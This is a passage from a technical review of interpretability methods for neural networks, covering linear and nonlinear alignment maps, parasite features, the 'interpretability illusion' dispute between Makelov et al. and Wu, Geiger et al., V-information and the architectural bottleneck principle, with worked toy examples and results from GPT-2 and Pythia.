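The experiments confirm parasites only for rotation+linear maps. The first theorem covers all invertible linear maps, which include these, but the researchers did not train the full class. Another theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions, and the evidence from trained models is only suggestive. The gender algorithm is false by construction, so a rotation that multiplies the odds by 13 in GPT-2 Medium has probably found at least a partial parasite, but Sutter and colleagues leave this open. In the addition task, restricting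 the search to rotations would have avoided the false result.

### A quotient that never reaches the answer

Parasites show that a successful swap can mislead, but they don't show how often networks leave readable information unused. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this in a task with an obvious sequence of intermediate steps. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

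⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from the training data.

The formula suggests computing the power B^D first, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes found all of these quantities. The table gives the best R² for each, compared with a linear regression on N, B and D themselves:

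| Quantity | Best R² from the network's states | Location | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | Token for D, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | 0.96 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | 0.96 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | Position that predicts the second answer digit, layer 9 | 0.33 |

In the test prompts, D comes after N and B, and only the positions that write the answer come after D. The state at D's token can therefore affect the answer only if those positions attend to it. The network may appear to work out the quotient at D's token and send it to the answer positions, but that would require this attention.

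Darade and Thorat tested what passes along this route. They ran the network on a donor prompt that differed in N, B or D alone and had a different answer. They then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions took from D's token, in every layer, with the donor's. Everything else came from the original prompt:

| What differs in the donor prompt | Gives the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
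|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

A donor with a different N and a different answer must have a different quotient, yet replacing the keys and values with the donor's had no effect on the answer. The answer positions get from D's token which digit to find, but the quotient there does not affect the answer. Attention heads with suitable weights could have read the quotient, since it was almost perfectly linearly readable.

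Blocking the answer positions' attention to D's token gave a similar result. Accuracy was 99.75% when the block started at layer 4, but fell to 35.06% when it started at layer 1. The network therefore relies mostly on early reads of D's token. A search for a small set of attention routes that could solve most problems found one with largely separate routes from N, B and D to the answer positions, though this set need not be the smallest or the only one.

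The quotient is readable partly because it is already readable before training. Probes could substantially decode the intermediate quantities from networks with random initial weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient at D's token, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect R². Random layers compute many nonlinear functions of their input, and a probe with hundreds of weights can combine them.

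The training data may also have made the network less likely to use the quotient at this token. Darade and Thorat trained on all six orders of N, B and D, and a token can't attend to later tokens. The network could therefore compute the quotient at D's token only in the two orders where D comes last, but it could always compute it at the answer positions, which follow all three numbers.

Their result is about the quotient at D's token. They did not analyse how the answer positions combine N, B and D, so the network may still calculate a quotient there and use it.

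### Directions that later layers cannot see

An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of the parasite problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated it with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also contains x, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. Now swap the state along (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x′ as the source and x as the base. The new state is

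((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The swap works perfectly, even though h₃ still contains the old value. The difference along the first neuron has activated the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write which of the two names to avoid, and later heads use this to copy the other name. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS to find one direction for the names' order among that MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream after the layer. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name:

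| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part in the row space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its part in the null space | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the row space and null space are those of its output matrix, and the null space has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. For the residual stream, they come from the query matrices of three heads that copy the name, so the null-space part can still affect other components. Removing the null-space part removes most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual stream direction's effect.

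Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the stream. They found an even stronger one after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't reflect anything the MLP learned.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Inputs vary the state along some directions, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A faithful direction can therefore have a large component in the null space, and they see no fault in using such a direction.

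Wu and colleagues' main example is h₃ in the toy network, which both sides regard as faithful. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap from x = 1 to x′ = 5 using only the row-space part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The swap keeps only 20% of the effect, so the null-space test would reject a faithful direction.

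This calculation depends on not rescaling the row-space part to unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the line that this part spans, which requires a unit vector and gives the full 5. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger.

Their broader criticism of the test still holds, because neither version singles out the suspicious direction in the toy network. With rescaling, the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives the full 5. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions instead of one.

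The toy network also has more than one reasonable description. Let a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. Then

y = √2a + √2b + h₃ = x − x + x

In these coordinates, the suspicious direction is a, one of three copies of the input, and b normally cancels it. Both research groups recognize that a rotation can make the suspicious direction look ordinary. Wu and colleagues conclude that several causal descriptions are correct in this case. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, although these components seem to have different functions.

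Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a preference can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this task, though, the model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and halving the log-odds would reduce that to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP, even if it rarely changes the answer.

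The reply's objection to another experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, later became a co-author of the original paper. In its published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

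Wu and colleagues seem right that a null-space part isn't a fault in itself. But parasite features show that the concern doesn't depend on null spaces. The model may use gender for pronouns, and its number direction is active in ordinary sentences, but a map that makes gender control the verb still misdescribes the model. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, where they expect fewer illusions because every update at a position passes through it. But Sutter and colleagues found their parasites there. The ranks of the input projections suggest that later layers together can respond to every direction, so a null-space test would not have caught these parasites.

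### Comparing a swap with an ordinary difference

If a variable is linearly readable, a single later neuron with the right weights could track it. But the trained network may have no component with those weights, or the component's response may not affect the output. A successful linear swap does not show that the network normally uses the variable, because the map itself may have connected the variable to the output.

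Comparing the swap with the difference that ordinary inputs produce is a useful check. In the gender example, replacing the whole state for "man" with the state for "woman" adds (2, 0), and the verb stays singular. Swapping z₁ adds (2, 2), which includes a change in number that the inputs never produced. In an actual case of number agreement, changing "key" to "keys" adds (0, 2), which changes the verb without using the map. The GPT-2 results fit the same pattern. Replacing the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, while replacing the whole residual stream state reversed that preference on average.

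This check can miss real variables whose effects cancel, as a and b do in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. The check is also uninformative when a state already contains the finished answer, as may happen at the last token of an addition prompt. Replacing the whole state would then change the answer whether or not the model had used a carry. Researchers then need to find out what particular components take from the state, as Darade and Thorat did by replacing the keys and values.

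## Matching the alignment map to the component that reads

Attention heads, MLP layers and the output layer can extract different information from the same state, so one limit on alignment maps may not suit them all. The limit could instead depend on which component reads the state. Researchers developed a version of this idea for probes before the dispute over alignment maps began.

### The architectural bottleneck principle

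*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier advice about probes into three principles. Under the linearity principle, which comes from Alain and Bengio, probes should be linear because the last layer needs linearly separable information. Under the maximum information principle, a probe should be as complex as it takes to extract everything the state contains. But the states of a model such as BERT (a transformer from 2018) contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so an unlimited probe can't distinguish one layer from another. Under the easy-extraction principle, probes should be simple because simple probes show how easily the information can be extracted.

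None of these principles covers what the network could do with the information. To measure how much a component could extract, Pimentel and colleagues propose using a probe with the same architecture. The probe is an MLP for an MLP layer and linear for the output layer, so Alain and Bengio's principle becomes a special case. Matching the probe to the component also corrects the third step of the readout argument, which was wrong because it covered only the component's first matrix.

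### V-information

To measure what a component could extract, Pimentel and colleagues use a quantity from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let 𝒱 be a family of readers (here not a class of alignment maps), each of which turns a state x into a probability for every value y of a variable. The uncertainty that remains after the best reader in the family has seen the state is

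H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

and the 𝒱-information is the reduction in uncertainty that the state brings:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

where H_𝒱(Y) is the uncertainty of the best reader that ignores the state. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to R² times the variable's variance.

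The equality example shows how much the family matters. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, with all four states equally common, and let E = ab. Each reader below feeds its output into a logistic function to get a probability:

| Reader of (a, b) | 𝒱-information about E |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum | 0 bits |
| One ReLU neuron | 0.31 bits |
| Two ReLU neurons | 1 bit |

The single neuron can separate one state, such as (1, 1), from the other three. Its output then determines E for that state but leaves E uncertain for the others. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit in every case, because a and b together determine E.

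Processing data can never increase its Shannon information about a variable, but it can increase its 𝒱-information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) clarifies that such processing only makes existing information more usable. An alignment map can do the same. The map (a, b) → (ab, b) raises the information a linear reader can get about E from 0 bits to 1.

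### The attentional probe

Pimentel and colleagues tested their principle on syntax, because attention heads are the only components of a transformer that combine several words. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. For words with states r_i and r_j, their attentional probe computes the score

α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j)

just as an attention head does, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same products over all possible trees. An English sentence of average length in their data, 15 words, has 15¹⁴ possible trees, but a theorem from graph theory gives the sum without listing them. K and Q have the same size as in a real head. The researchers trained them to predict trees and left the language model frozen.

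They estimated the total syntactic information in English sentences at 31.2 bits, using a deeper network as the probe. In each model's best layer, the attentional probe recovered most of it:

| Model | Best layer | Bits recovered | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A more constrained probe, modelled on earlier "structural probes", uses the same matrix for K and Q, so the score between two words is the same in both directions. It recovered at most 23 bits, and a researcher who relied on it would underestimate what an attention head could extract. States from an untrained transformer gave much less, so this nonlinear probe distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than the RevNets did in several of Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

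The researchers then put the weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula. No head produced anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. Each head may use part of the tree, but the probe can't show whether this happens because it only sets an upper limit on what a head uses. Pimentel and colleagues leave open how close real heads come to that limit.

Direct applications of the principle since then seem to be rare. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a review, repeats it as an argument for nonlinear probes. The "attention probes" in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) come from a different line of work, despite their name, and don't copy any one component of the model. They pass each token's state through an MLP, then use a learned query vector to weight the tokens in a single overall score.

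### Extending the principle to alignment maps

Pimentel and colleagues stated the principle for probes, and Pimentel's later paper with Sutter does not use it to choose among alignment maps. Extending it to alignment maps takes some interpretation, because an alignment map must be invertible and most components are not. One reasonable version lets an alignment map assign a coordinate to a variable only if the component that reads the state could compute that coordinate.

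For a value projection or the output layer, the principle requires each coordinate of the map to be a weighted sum. One can add further weighted sums until the map is an invertible matrix, so the result is a linear map. For an attention score, the principle also allows products of two weighted sums, because a position can attend to itself.

The principle allows a much wider range of maps for an MLP layer. Four ReLU neurons can compute ab, so the principle permits the map (a, b) → (ab, b), which fits every network that solves the equality task.

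If the reader is the rest of the network, the principle may exclude almost nothing. No finite network can compute every map that the triviality theorem might need, but much simpler maps can already fit an untrained model. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, twelve blocks follow the middle layer, each with an MLP layer of 4,096 neurons. Sutter and colleagues reached nearly 100% IIA on this model before training, using RevNets with eight layers and a hidden size of only 64. Limiting the map to the size of the remaining layers would hardly exclude a RevNet that small. In the hierarchical equality task, by contrast, the main nonlinear map had ten layers and the network only three, so a limit on depth would have excluded the map. This version of the principle therefore gets looser as networks get larger.

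Pimentel and colleagues saw the same danger for probes. They split a probe's measured loss into the uncertainty that no probe could remove, the loss added by restricting the family of probes, the loss added by imperfect training, and measurement error. If the family is as expressive as all of BERT, the restriction adds little loss, so differences in the measured loss may mostly reflect how well the probe trained. They warn that such an analysis may be vacuous.

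The search for nonlinear alignment maps also depended on how long training ran. On the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then fell suddenly. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm did not fit.

### Why a nonlinear reader does not justify a nonlinear map

There is a good objection to extending this principle from probes to alignment maps. A probe replaces the component, so giving it the same architecture applies the component's power only once. An alignment map acts before the component, which still runs afterwards. In an interchange intervention, the state passes through φ, the swap, φ⁻¹ and then the component. If φ is nonlinear, the component applies its own nonlinear step in addition to the map's.

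The network N₂, which computes equality with four neurons, shows what the extra step can do. Take the map (a, b) → (ab, b) and two interventions:

| Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | Source minus base | State after the swap | Change to the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

In the first row, a is 1 in both the base and the source, yet the intervention sets it to −1. The map computes which value of a will make the network produce the required answer. N₂ then receives a new pair of inputs and computes E from them as usual, so it never receives E as a separate quantity. The intervention shows that N₂ computes equality correctly, which we already knew from its ordinary outputs.

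*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, in causal abstraction generally, exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

A linear map avoids the extra step. Suppose φ multiplies the normalized state by an invertible matrix A, and the component computes g(Wx). After a swap has produced new coordinates z, the component computes

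g(W A⁻¹ z)

and WA⁻¹ is just another input matrix. Everything after the swap still has the form of a single component. With a nonlinear map, the network computes g(Wφ⁻¹(z)), which is usually a deeper function. For the same reason, an invertible matrix never changes the 𝒱-information about any variable, as long as 𝒱 contains every reader of the form g(Wx), with g fixed and W free to vary.

This seems a better use of the architecture than the original readout argument. Because each component starts with a matrix, a linear change of coordinates doesn't expand what the component can compute, though the matrix doesn't make every usable variable linearly readable.

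For the raw stream, the argument favours rotations in particular. Normalization comes before the matrix, and a rotation R leaves the length of a state unchanged, so with γ folded into the next matrix

RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h)

and the next matrix can absorb R. An invertible matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the divisor by different amounts for different states, so the next matrix cannot absorb it. (With LayerNorm, the rotation must also leave the direction of the mean alone.)

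Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use a similar symmetry to choose probes. They prove that if two models with linear output layers always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, turns one model's final states into the other's. A family of probes should therefore give equivalent results after any such change of coordinates. If the family must also be finite-dimensional, the only possibilities are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree 1 case.

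So symmetry alone does not single out linear functions. Degree-2 functions are just as stable, and they include x₁x₂, the product that recovers e₂ from the state (e₁, e₁e₂). On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor's simplest degree-2 probe, a product of two weighted sums plus a linear part, beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points in Pythia models of several sizes. The points are on a 100-point scale that measures how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. A researcher who prefers degree 1 has to justify that by simplicity, since an unrestricted degree-2 probe on a 768-dimensional state has 296,065 coefficients and a linear one has 769.

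The reply fits E in N₂ well, because N₂ computes E, but it fits less well when an earlier layer has stored a variable in a nonlinear code. For example, linear maps can't separate an angle from a radius stored in the same plane, but a map to polar coordinates can. It does so without computing anything that the rest of the network is supposed to compute, so rejecting that map for adding a nonlinear step would mean rejecting the correct description of the code.

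Linear maps can also perform computations that the network doesn't. For example, the parasite that links gender to verb number needs only a subtraction, which is linear. A later matrix could absorb the change of coordinates, but the swap still moves the state in a direction that ordinary changes of gender never produce.

### Complexity limits and control tasks

Researchers in the probing debate tried to limit probe complexity without deciding in advance how networks encode information. Pareto probing reports the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Minimum description length probing counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Either approach could apply to alignment maps, with IIA in place of accuracy.

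The equality example is discouraging for this approach, because the problematic map needs only one conditional sign change. Sutter and colleagues' results on the task (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) also suggest that the preferred algorithm can depend on the map's complexity. In the network where they planted neither algorithm, linear IIA for the algorithm that computes a ∧ b and b ∧ c fell to nearly 50% in later layers, below that of the algorithm that computes b and a ∨ c. With one-layer RevNets, the former reached nearly perfect IIA even at a hidden size of 4, while the latter never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any hidden size. Nobody knows which algorithm this network uses, if either, so the curve of accuracy against complexity cannot show where to stop adding complexity. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between expressivity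 and identifiability.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, use a comparison instead of a limit. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and checked whether a probe learned these as easily as real grammatical labels. If it did, its success on the real labels was weak evidence about the network. Arora and colleagues applied the idea to causal abstraction in 2024.

One possible control for alignment maps is to fit them to an untrained network. When training and test sentences share names, a RevNet reaches perfect IIA on the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but this is almost no evidence that the model learned the algorithm, because RevNets do nearly as well on the untrained model. Linear maps do better on this control, since their IIA is much higher on the trained model. Another control is to test a false algorithm, and some linear maps fail it. The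 rotation+linear maps that made a carry add 10 to a sum in Llama could also make it add any number from 1 to 9.

Controls therefore work for both linear and nonlinear maps, and they do not depend on a theory of how components read. Their weakness is that passing one control is little evidence that the map would pass the others, and someone has to think of the false algorithm that the map would also fit.

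### Generalization to new inputs

Another way to restrain the map is to require it to work on inputs unlike its training inputs. Statistical theory supports a weak version of this. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of 𝒱-information shrinks as the number of samples grows, and that more complex families generally need more samples. But the guarantee covers only new samples from the same source. In the equality task, RevNets succeeded on new random inputs even when the network was untrained, so testing on ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem.

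With new names in indirect object identification, neither kind of map found an alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Both still worked in the trained model, and the RevNet worked better than the linear map. In discussing this experiment, Sutter and colleagues say only that the learned map fails to generalize, which could wrongly suggest that nonlinear maps fail on new names in general.

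The difference from the equality task may come from how the inputs relate to one another. In the equality task, new random vectors fall in the same range as those the map was trained on, so a smooth map can treat them similarly. In an untrained language model, the vector for a new name has no particular relation to the vectors for familiar names, so what the map learned about those doesn't help with the new one. Training the language model gives names a common structure that a map can use.

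This is the most encouraging result for nonlinear maps, because the test separated the trained model from the untrained one without requiring the map to be linear. However, it covers only one algorithm in one model. The experiment did not include a false algorithm, so it doesn't show that a RevNet would fail to fit one on new names. The trained model contains a great deal of general structure, which a powerful map could use to fit either a true algorithm or a false one.

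A public benchmark now includes a similar check. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to locate causal variables in four language models. Entrants choose how to transform the states, and the organizers test the result with interventions. For indirect object identification, the private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. The one team that entered this part made substantial gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations.

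In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for generalization from the philosophy of explanation. They accept the triviality theorem and still think almost any successful map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. Suppose a child learns hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the explanation is that the child compares two judgements of sameness, we should expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that works only for the original objects misses what the child can do.

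They suggest that a map is more likely to pass this test if it uses parts that are "native to how the system works", and that this may partly justify linear maps. They cite research by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, where some other methods might fail. In one such task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, with the currency changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. This is evidence that variables found with linear maps can be useful, but the study used only linear maps, so it doesn't show that nonlinear ones would predict less well.

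### How linear maps follow training

Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA at many points during the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn indirect object identification at around step 3,000. Eight-layer RevNets had nearly perfect IIA throughout. With four layers, IIA dipped at step 1,000, possibly because the model was then relying mostly on word frequency and not using context. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

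This looks like evidence for linear maps, since an alignment map should not find an algorithm in a model that hasn't learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could not turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

The point about absorbing matrices explains part of the pattern. A linear map adds no nonlinear step, so any nonlinear computation after the swap has to come from the network, and an untrained network is unlikely to do the right one. But a false algorithm might show the same pattern. A parasite needs one direction that separates two kinds of input and another that controls the output, and training is likely to strengthen both. Researchers would have to fit linear maps for a false algorithm at the same training steps to find out whether linear IIA rises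 specifically because the network learns the right algorithm.
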